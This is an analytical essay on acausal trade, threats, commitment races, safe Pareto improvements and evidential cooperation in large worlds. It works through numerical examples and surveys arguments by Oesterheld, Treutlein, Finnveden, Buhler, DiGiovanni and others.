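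She also needs to know *her partner's goals*. If Samir wants tapestries, he will foresee her statues and have no reason to plant anything. He must also care about what happens in places he will never visit. The reply on LessWrong to doubts about this is that people already care about strangers in distant countries, and even wish that people long dead had not suffered. That is true, but people also want things that a distant partner can't give them, as when Samir wants to eat ice cream.

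Finally, *what Samir does must depend on what he predicts Tara will do*. If he would plant ten gardens whatever he predicted, Tara should plant one too, making eleven. If he would never plant any, carving would leave her with none.

### When only one side predicts well

Suppose that Samir's forecasts of Tara are 99% accurate but her forecasts of him are no better than a coin toss. One good predictor is enough in Newcomb's problem because the chooser knows the rule by which the predictor fills the box. It isn't enough here, because Tara has to work out for herself how Samir's choice depends on his forecast.

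Samir has no reason to adopt the rule she hopes for. Even if he is certain that Tara exists and would like to trade, the benefit he can expect from planting gardens, less the statue it costs him, is

(2 × 0.5 − 1) × 10 − 1 = −1 statue

Tara cannot tell whether Samir will plant gardens, so she is as likely to carve if he does as if he doesn't. He therefore carves a statue for himself. If Tara understands his position, she plants her own garden. If she carves in the hope that he will be generous, he foresees it and still carves his own statue, so there are eleven statues and no gardens. Each agent has a reason to help only if the other predicts accurately enough, so both must be above the threshold.

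One-sided prediction can be enough if the worse predictor can observe what the other has done. Parfit's hitchhiker does not need to predict the driver's choice, because she can see that he has taken her to the city. A commenter on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026) finds it fairly natural to keep one's side of a bargain when the other party's descendants will eventually check. The commenter is most sceptical about trades that are acausal "in both directions", such as Tara and Samir's.

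A partner can also know too much to cooperate. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers distant superintelligences that already know everything we do. Our actions may be fixed from their point of view, which would leave them nothing to influence. Suppose Samir reasons like Eve and, before making up his mind, becomes certain that Tara will carve. Planting gardens would then tell him nothing new about her, so he would keep his day for himself, just as Eve keeps her $1,000 once she is in the city. If Tara foresaw this, she would not carve. A very good predictor can therefore be a reliable partner only if he sticks to a policy that was best before he made his forecast, as a follower of UDT does.

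### Settling on the same bargain

With only one day each, Tara and Samir have little to bargain over. If they have ten days each, they could spend all of them working for each other, producing 100 gardens and 100 statues. But Samir might offer only two days of planting for ten days of carving. Tara would then get 20 gardens, which is still better than the 10 she could plant alone, and Samir would get 108 statues. He would have eight more statues than if they both worked all ten days for each other, and she would have 80 fewer gardens. Tara could make the reverse demand. Since they cannot talk, each has to guess which bargain the other has in mind, and if they guess differently, they may not trade.

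A rule for fair division might help, but the agents may apply the same rule differently. In an example from *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, another agent can pay $1 to give you $10, and you can send it any sum. If you send x dollars, it gains x − 1 and you gain 10 − x. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains, which here means sending $5.50.

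Now suppose that the other agent could also have given you $1 at no cost to itself. If you think it would have done so even without a deal, you count your gain from the deal as only 9 − x. Under Nash's rule, you then send $5, but the other agent expects $5.50 because it never regarded the free dollar as yours. You both follow the same rule but make different assumptions about what happens without a deal.

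*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that such problems reduce the value of cooperating at a distance but don't eliminate it. It also mentions unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make such cooperation irrelevant. Another commenter on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* proposes a shared contract, a policy that every party agrees to follow and whose terms can depend on who signs. If the terms were simple enough to calculate, Tara and Samir could each work them out without a detailed model of the other. They would still have to choose the same contract, though this might be easier than agreeing on every exchange separately.

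### Threats at a distance

Suppose ten gardens already grow on Samir's land, and he decides to spend his day burning them unless he predicts that Tara will carve statues. Carving now saves ten gardens instead of producing ten, so the condition is the same as before, except that the harm he threatens replaces the benefit b. If Tara reasons like Eve, she gives in to the threat whenever she would have traded.

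Fiona would refuse, as she refuses blackmail from other good predictors, because Samir would lose a statue by carrying out the threat. Someone who would burn the gardens regardless of what he predicted could still harm her, but giving in would not help.

Distance makes threats harder in one respect. Samir can't send Tara a letter, so she can give in only to a threat she has worked out for herself. If she can't predict him, he gains nothing by threatening her. Her ignorance therefore prevents trade but also protects her from threats. If she learns enough about him to trade, she will probably also learn what he might threaten.

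To refuse threats while accepting offers, Tara has to tell them apart. Suppose Samir will leave the gardens alone if she carves. This is an offer if he would otherwise clear them for a quarry, but a threat if he would clear them only to put pressure on her. The difference depends on what he would have done if he had never thought about her, which she may find even harder to predict than what he will actually do.

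### Commitment races

If Samir is sure to refuse every bargain except two days for ten, Tara does better to accept it than not to trade. So each might try to commit to a favourable demand before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a danger for agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they make threats when threats will work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

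Tara and Samir can race to commit first even though neither can see when the other acts. The race depends on how much each has learned about the other before committing. If Tara works out that Samir has already committed, she has a reason to give in. If she commits before thinking about him, he has a reason to give in once he works out what she has done. So each is under pressure to stop thinking and commit. If both do, they may lock in demands that can't both be met.

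Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this may not make careful commitments, because they have to commit early to gain an advantage, when they may not yet know enough to be careful. He answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people by saying that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an artificial agent might do it by altering its own code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

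Racing to commit first only helps against agents who give in. If Samir knows that Tara will reject any unfair demand, however early he makes it, he gains nothing by making one. But they may disagree about what is unfair. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each commit to punishing bullies and discover years later that they define bullying differently. One uses Nash's solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

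For example, suppose they have to divide 100 acres, the first can use at most 60, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives them 50 acres each, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 37.5 acres and the second 62.5, so each gets 62.5% of the most it could have had. If the first insists on 50 acres and the second on 62.5, their demands add up to 112.5 acres, so each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

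### Safe Pareto improvements

The agents could try to make disagreement less harmful instead of trying to agree on what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides who would otherwise fight over some territory. They could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. If the territory is worth 100 to each side, the stronger side would win 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, then war is worth 40 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40.

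An earlier version of the idea was meant to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed *surrogate goals* in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. Tara might make herself care as much about keeping a pile of pebbles unpainted as about keeping ten gardens. Samir could then threaten to paint the pebbles instead of burning the gardens. If bargaining broke down and he carried out the threat, no gardens would burn. For this to work, he must believe that she cares about the pebbles, and threatening them must serve him at least as well as threatening the gardens. She must also give in as readily as before, or he will go back to threatening the gardens.

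DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two people use programs to arrange a meeting.

| | Second program picks slot 1 | Second program picks slot 2 | Second program picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First program picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First program picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

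Each person may expect the other to submit a program that gives in to anyone who always demands their favourite slot. Both then submit programs that always demand their own favourite, and they never meet. Being able to read code does not prevent this, because each person must choose a program before seeing the other's.

DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem by adding a renegotiation step. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs would replace it with the same better outcome, they switch to that outcome. Otherwise they follow the original instructions. Here the two people could have their programs replace any clash with slot 3, so each gets 1 instead of 0. Neither gives up a chance of getting their favourite slot, because the change applies only when the original demands clash.

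DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some program that renegotiates, if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it and they choose to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, each player is also willing to renegotiate at least as far as the *Pareto meet minimum*, where everyone gets their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the lowest payoff either player gets in them is 1, so both are sure of at least 1 whatever they originally demanded.

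The proof guarantees only this, which in some games is very little. In the dispute over 100 acres, one efficient outcome gives everything to the second agent, so the first is guaranteed nothing. The second is guaranteed 40 acres, because the first cannot use more than 60. If each could use all 100, neither would be guaranteed anything. They could still agree to renegotiate to a better outcome, but they would have to pick the same one, so they would face the original bargaining problem again.

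DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, stresses that these improvements need not shift bargaining power or require a shared idea of fairness. But an agent may already have made a commitment that rules them out, or may weaken the other side's incentive to accept them. The agenda describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Unless they had left room to renegotiate, they could no longer do so. It can also be hard to tell whether an improvement exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give fast methods for some versions of the question but show that others are NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves every case of those.

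Tara and Samir face a further obstacle because they cannot read each other's code. Each would have to predict what the other would demand at first, whether the other would renegotiate, and which outcome the other would accept instead. That takes more detailed prediction than the exchange of statues for gardens, and a mistake about any of these could leave them with the original clash.

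## Cooperation across a large universe

Tara and Samir each need a detailed forecast of the other before either has a reason to help. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes cooperation that doesn't require such forecasts. A large enough universe contains many agents who reason as we do but want other things. If choosing to respect their goals makes it more likely that they choose to respect ours, everyone can gain. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, after Hofstadter's word for cooperation among people who reason alike. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

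### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. The universe contains a great many civilisations that can never affect one another. This could be true of a single infinite universe or of a collection of universes.
2. Some of their members think about cooperation much as we do, so our decision is evidence about theirs.
3. Some of those members have different goals from ours.
4. They care about what happens in our part of the universe, we care about what happens in theirs, and each side can sometimes advance the other's goals cheaply.
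5. A correlation between decisions can be a reason to act, even if neither decision affects the other.

For example, a woman who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with little of it left. She could advance her own goal by 1 unit, or build a flourishing society that people with other goals would value at 100 units. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art might live in a world full of art, where small efforts would relieve a great deal of suffering. If they reason alike and both help, each gains much at little sacrifice. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends a general policy of advancing the goals of other people who accept the argument whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can advance our own.

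Oesterheld thinks the argument has little force among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. In one of his examples, twenty people must each decide by post whether to cooperate. A postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so if she reasons like Eve, she defects. The others have heard similar predictions and defect for the same reason. We can't get this kind of evidence about anyone outside the observable universe.

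Our choice may be only weakly correlated with any one stranger's. But if a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

Oesterheld also works through an idealised case. Each of n agents has a different goal, and they all make the same decision. An agent can produce s units of its own goal, or h units of the goals of each of k agents chosen at random. If everyone chooses to help, each agent can expect to receive

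n × (k/n) × h = kh

Helping is therefore better whenever kh is greater than s. If k is 1, an agent should help whenever it can do even slightly more for a stranger's goal than for its own, so its own goal has no priority. This result depends on the assumption that everyone is perfectly correlated with everyone else, whatever their goals.

### Cooperation without a particular partner

In acausal trade, each side acts because it predicts that the other will do something in return. In ECL, a person needs only a rough idea of which goals are common among those who reason as she does, rather than a model of any particular agent.

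As Drescher noted, the people an agent helps need not be the people who help that agent. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that Alice should help Charlie, following the rule "help the person whose choice is evidence about yours". If Bob follows the same rule, he helps Alice.

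The difference from trade may be smaller than it looks. A commenter on the same list of answers points out that two people might reason alike until one of them starts thinking about ECL, which could break the correlation. So each needs some reason to believe the other is also taking the correlation into account, and working this out could be a lot like the forecasts trading partners make about each other.

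### Which decision theories support it

Eve, who follows EDT, accepts the fifth premise as it stands, but Carl, who follows CDT, rejects it, and no commitment he makes can affect distant civilisations. Oesterheld notes a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since Carl's present commitments would affect his successors in many future branches.

Fiona's case is harder. She would cooperate with a distant machine that ran her decision procedure on the same inputs, but those inputs include her goals, and ECL requires partners with other goals. If she supposes that the procedure returns "help" for someone with her goals, it is not obvious that she may also suppose it returns "help" for someone with different goals. This is Schwarz's worry about how far such suppositions extend.

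She might avoid the problem by choosing a policy that covers every goal she could have had. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) imagines a thousand agents who are identical except for the serial number each one sees. loops suspects that a version of FDT that chooses single acts would treat their decisions as independent, while a version that chooses policies would not.

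Choosing policies is not enough for cooperation if the agents' decision procedures differ. Real agents cannot carry out FDT perfectly, so each approximates it with its own shortcuts. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that neither of two such agents' approximations depends on the other. When one agent, Fiona, supposes a different output for her own approximation, the other agent's output stays the same, so she defects. Any slight difference between the approximations is enough to cause this, and there are so many ways to approximate the theory that an exact match is very unlikely. If she instead asked how probable the other agent's cooperation was *given* her own, she would notice that similar approximations tend to agree, and she might cooperate.

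*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively suggests that supporters of FDT at least want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies. For FDT to recommend this, they would need the account of similarity that Levinstein and Soares say they lack. They may not be able to find one if jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, is right that the suppositions FDT requires are not well defined. For now, EDT supports ECL much more clearly than FDT does.

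### Two goals

Even a follower of EDT should not always cooperate. Suppose there are a million civilisations that value A and a million that value B. A civilisation that spends everything on its own goal produces 1 unit of it, and one that compromises produces 0.7 units of each. The 0.7 is roughly right if output grows with the square root of spending, because half the resources then produce √0.5, or about 0.71 units.

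If every civilisation pursues its own goal, together they produce a million units of A and a million of B. If they all compromise, they produce 2,000,000 × 0.7 = 1,400,000 units of each, which is 40% more.

But no civilisation chooses for all of them. When an A-civilisation compromises, it produces 0.3 fewer units of A. Its choice is also evidence that other A-civilisations will compromise, and each of those produces 0.3 fewer units too. Each B-civilisation that compromises, on the other hand, produces 0.7 units of A that it would not have produced otherwise. Let y be the number of A-civilisations that the chooser can expect to bring along by compromising, including itself, and x the number of B-civilisations. Compromising is worthwhile if

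0.7x > 0.3y

So x must be more than 3/7 of y, or about 43%.

Suppose that by compromising, an A-civilisation becomes one percentage point more confident that each of the others will, so that y is about 10,000. The result depends on how much more confident it becomes about each B-civilisation:

| Increase in confidence about each B-civilisation | B-civilisations brought along (x) | Expected change in units of A |
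|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 | +4,000 |
| 0.5 points | 5,000 | +500 |
| 0.4 points | 4,000 | −200 |
| None | 0 | −3,000 |

If all the correlations were a tenth as strong, the gains and losses would be about a tenth as large, but their signs would be the same. The size of the universe therefore supports the argument less than one might expect, since it lets weak correlations add up among the A-civilisations that give something away as well as among the B-civilisations that give something back.

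A smaller compromise can still be worthwhile when an equal one is not. With square-root returns, an A-civilisation that spends 14% of its resources on B produces about 0.93 units of A and 0.37 of B. If the B-civilisations it brings along do the same in reverse, and x is 4,000, the change is

0.37 × 4,000 − 0.07 × 10,000 = +780 units of A

### Treutlein's bargaining model

Deciding how much to offer is a bargaining problem, although nobody can actually bargain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds a model of it in which each player has a *type*, consisting of her goals and her circumstances. If there are n players, what a player of type t can expect is

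u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is how much a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t. When n is very large, what a player produces for herself hardly matters. A compromise benefits her type if the expected gains from other types exceed the expected losses from players of her own type who also compromise. This generalizes the condition 0.7x > 0.3y. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other players reason similarly enough.

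One of Treutlein's examples has two types and square-root returns. Let q be the weight each type gives to the other. Without a deal, each expects 1 − q units of its own goal per player. Under the best deal that treats both types alike, each spends a share q² / (q² + (1 − q)²) of its resources on the other's goal and expects √(q² + (1 − q)²) units.

| Weight q given to the other type | Share spent on the other's goal | Gain from the deal |
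|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the gain shrinks by a factor of nearly 70, because each type expects fewer partners and each partner gives less. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". The gain shrinks more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the first resources spent on a neglected goal then achieve much more.

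To gain as much as possible from cooperating, the players must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. If they used different weights, some further deal would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld proposes setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. Treutlein objects that this can leave some players worse off than if nobody had compromised. He prefers Nash's bargaining solution, partly because players who cannot talk to each other might all think of it.

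Treutlein also examines whether such a compromise can be an equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, everyone pursues their own goal, because nobody's act affects anyone else's. In Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, the players have beliefs about how their acts are correlated, and each player's act is the best available given what it indicates about the others' acts. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it makes some players better off than an ordinary equilibrium does and none worse off. Nash's solution meets this condition, but so do many rival compromises. So the beliefs ECL requires can be consistent, but the theorem gives no reason to think distant agents hold them.

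Some players may also do better by leaving others out. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example with three players. The first can press a button that costs the first and third players $1 each and gives the second $3. The second has a matching button that costs the second and third $1 each and gives the first $3. The third can pay $1 to give the others $1 each. If only the first two cooperate, they gain $2 each and the third loses $2. If all three cooperate, the total gain is $3. The first two will insist on at least $2 each, since they can get that without the third. The third therefore loses at least $1 however they share the money, and would rather nobody cooperated.

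Treutlein finds that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable in this way. When the players' contributions add up, a stable compromise always exists if any group that breaks away expects the remaining players to choose the efficient response that is worst for that group. If the remaining players would instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise.

### Partners in unequal positions

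Distant civilisations will rarely have the same options. In Finnveden's main example, some agents want paperclips and others want staples. A paperclip-lover can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while a staple-lover pays $6 for either. When an agent cooperates, she becomes 20 percentage points more confident that each agent with her own goal will cooperate, and 10 points more confident that each agent with the other goal will.

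If everyone who cooperated spent all their money on the other side's goal, the paperclip-lovers would lose by it, since they would bring along twice as many of their own kind as of the staple-lovers. But they could offer less. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that staple-lovers who cooperate make only paperclips, while paperclip-lovers who cooperate spend a fraction f of their money on staples. The two groups gain if

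Paperclip-lovers: 0.1 × 1 > 0.2 × f, so f is below 1/2

Staple-lovers: 0.1 × 6f > 0.2 × 1, so f is above 1/3

Both groups gain if f is between a third and a half. Finnveden derives a general test for whether any such deal exists. For each side, one divides its influence over the other side by its influence over its own, and divides the benefit it receives by the cost it pays. A deal is possible if the product of all four ratios is greater than 1. Here, with the benefits and costs of complete cooperation, the product is

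(0.1 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.2) × (1 / 1) × (6 / 1) = 1.5

The sizes of the groups do not affect the result. If there were twice as many staple-lovers, paperclip-lovers would receive twice as much help and would have to give more in return, so f would have to be between two-thirds and 1. In the A and B example, the test becomes (x/y)² × (7/3)² > 1, so the threshold is still 43%.

When people's options differ this much, it is unclear which of one person's acts corresponds to which of another's. Finnveden suggests that they share the more abstract decision of whether to look for a joint policy that everyone expects to benefit from and then do their part. Staple-lovers and paperclip-lovers can both make that decision, even though it leads them to different acts. But they must know enough about one another's beliefs to find the same policy, and Finnveden admits that the method may fail if everyone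 is making wild guesses.

### Are we correlated with the right people?

ECL depends on our decisions being good evidence about people with other goals, relative to how good they are as evidence about people who share ours. In a December post, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that they probably aren't. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, and he doubts that ECL should guide what people do.

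Buhler gives a reason to expect this in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* ("cause prio" means deciding which of the world's problems to work on). When two animals look and behave alike, they are usually related. Similarly, if two people's decisions are correlated, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, which also shapes what they value. A woman deciding after lunch is surely more correlated with herself before lunch than with a random stranger elsewhere in the universe who also accepts ECL.

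Oesterheld had answered a similar objection by pointing out that agents with very different goals can follow the same decision theory. Buhler replies that their decisions correlate only if they also process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence, and that small things like a person's mood, or who told her about an argument, could break the correlation.

Buhler's two points have different consequences. If accidents of mood weaken our correlation with everybody equally, x and y shrink in proportion and ECL's advice doesn't change. Shared origins are a more serious problem because they make x smaller relative to y. The more there is to gain from compromise, the smaller x can be with cooperation still worthwhile. If a compromise produced 0.95 units of each goal instead of 0.7, x would need to be only about 5% of y. Nobody has a way to measure the real ratio, so the objection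 shows only that ECL could fail, even for someone who accepts EDT.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that a more abstract decision, like Finnveden's, might avoid the problem. People could commit to benefiting the combined goals of everyone they cooperate with in this way. Civilisations with different goals might be in similar positions when they consider that commitment, even if their later options had little in common. A commenter doubts that intending to help is the same as making one's future self help. When an occasion to help arises, a person will have to decide again in her own circumstances, and by then her choice may be evidence only about people in very similar circumstances.

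### Correlation as a matter of opinion

It is also unclear what would make an estimate of such a correlation correct. Eve has to judge how likely a distant agent is to compromise if her own reasoning leads her to compromise, and how likely if it does not. Only one of these will happen, so nothing can test her judgement about the other. Two agents might agree about every fact they could check, including every theorem, and still disagree permanently about how strongly they are correlated.

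This does not stop Eve from deciding, because EDT tells her to use her own probabilities. But it could prevent cooperation, because her partners use theirs. Suppose that the A-civilisations think that the B-civilisations they bring along amount to 60% of the A-civilisations they bring along, while the B-civilisations think their own corresponding figure is 30%. Finnveden's test then gives

0.6 × 0.3 × (7/3)² ≈ 0.98

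so the two sides cannot reach a deal by scaling the equal compromise up or down on either side. If both believed 60%, the result would be 1.96. Neighbours who kept missing out on cooperation might notice and revise their estimates, but distant civilisations would never find out what they had missed.

### Unknown goals

The A-civilisations know that their partners want B, but we do not know what ours want. Let g be the probability that a civilisation trying to help its partners has identified their goal correctly. The condition for an equal compromise becomes 0.7gx > 0.3y. If x equals y, g must be above about 43%, and if x is half of y, g must be above about 86%.

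Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about other agents' values by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He recommends things that many different agents would probably welcome, such as ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about ECL, because they will be better at working out what others want. Buhler answers that the agents we are correlated with may not be typical of everyone who accepts ECL, so we may learn little about our actual partners even from good evidence about the wider group.

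According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld estimated in conversation that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. With two goals and square-root returns, universal compromise is worth as much as doubling everyone's resources. Even the lower figure of 1.5 would require x to be about 71% of y and everyone to know what the others wanted. Oesterheld may be assuming more goals or steeper gains, but someone who accepts Buhler's argument about shared origins should expect much less.

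### The Evidentialist's Wager

Carl might act on these correlations even though he thinks CDT is probably right. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues including Oesterheld and Treutlein, argues that he should if he is altruistic and at all unsure about decision theory.

Their example is Newcomb's problem with one dose of a cure for a fatal disease in place of the $1,000 and ten doses in place of the million. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box saves nine more lives by EDT's calculation, while taking both saves one more by CDT's. Let c be Carl's confidence in EDT. If he weights each theory's verdict by his confidence in it, he should take one box when

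9c > 1 − c

which is to say when c is above 10%. Now suppose that, counting himself, he can expect 1,000 more people across the universe to take one box if he does. By EDT's calculation, taking one box now saves 9,000 more lives. CDT's figure is still one, because he does not affect the other people's choices. He should therefore take one box if c is above about 0.01%. MacAskill and colleagues say that the same reasoning applies to someone who is unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT.

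The argument assumes that people should hedge between decision theories instead of simply following the correct one. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a variation in which one box is certainly empty and the other may hold $1 million. According to CDT, taking the empty box as well makes no difference, but according to EDT, it costs the chooser $980,000. It seems obvious that she should leave the empty box, even if she is 90% confident in CDT. They also imagine a $5 book from the future that proves which theory is correct. According to either theory, she should save her money and act at once, but refusing to buy the book would seem reckless when lives are at stake.

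Hedging also requires a common scale for comparing a life saved according to EDT with a life saved according to CDT. Even with such a scale, someone almost certain of CDT may feel that a tiny probability of enormous stakes is controlling her decisions, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this objection for anyone that confident in CDT, but denies that such confidence is justified. An infinite universe may also contain infinitely many correlated choosers, in which case ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite total whether each of them saves one life or ten, though this is a problem for anyone who adds up value across such a universe.

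In the medical example, everybody wants to save lives, so each extra person who takes one box is good news, but in ECL each extra A-civilisation that compromises is bad news for A. If x is below 43% of y, Eve herself refuses the equal compromise, so Carl has no reason to accept it, however much weight he gives to EDT.
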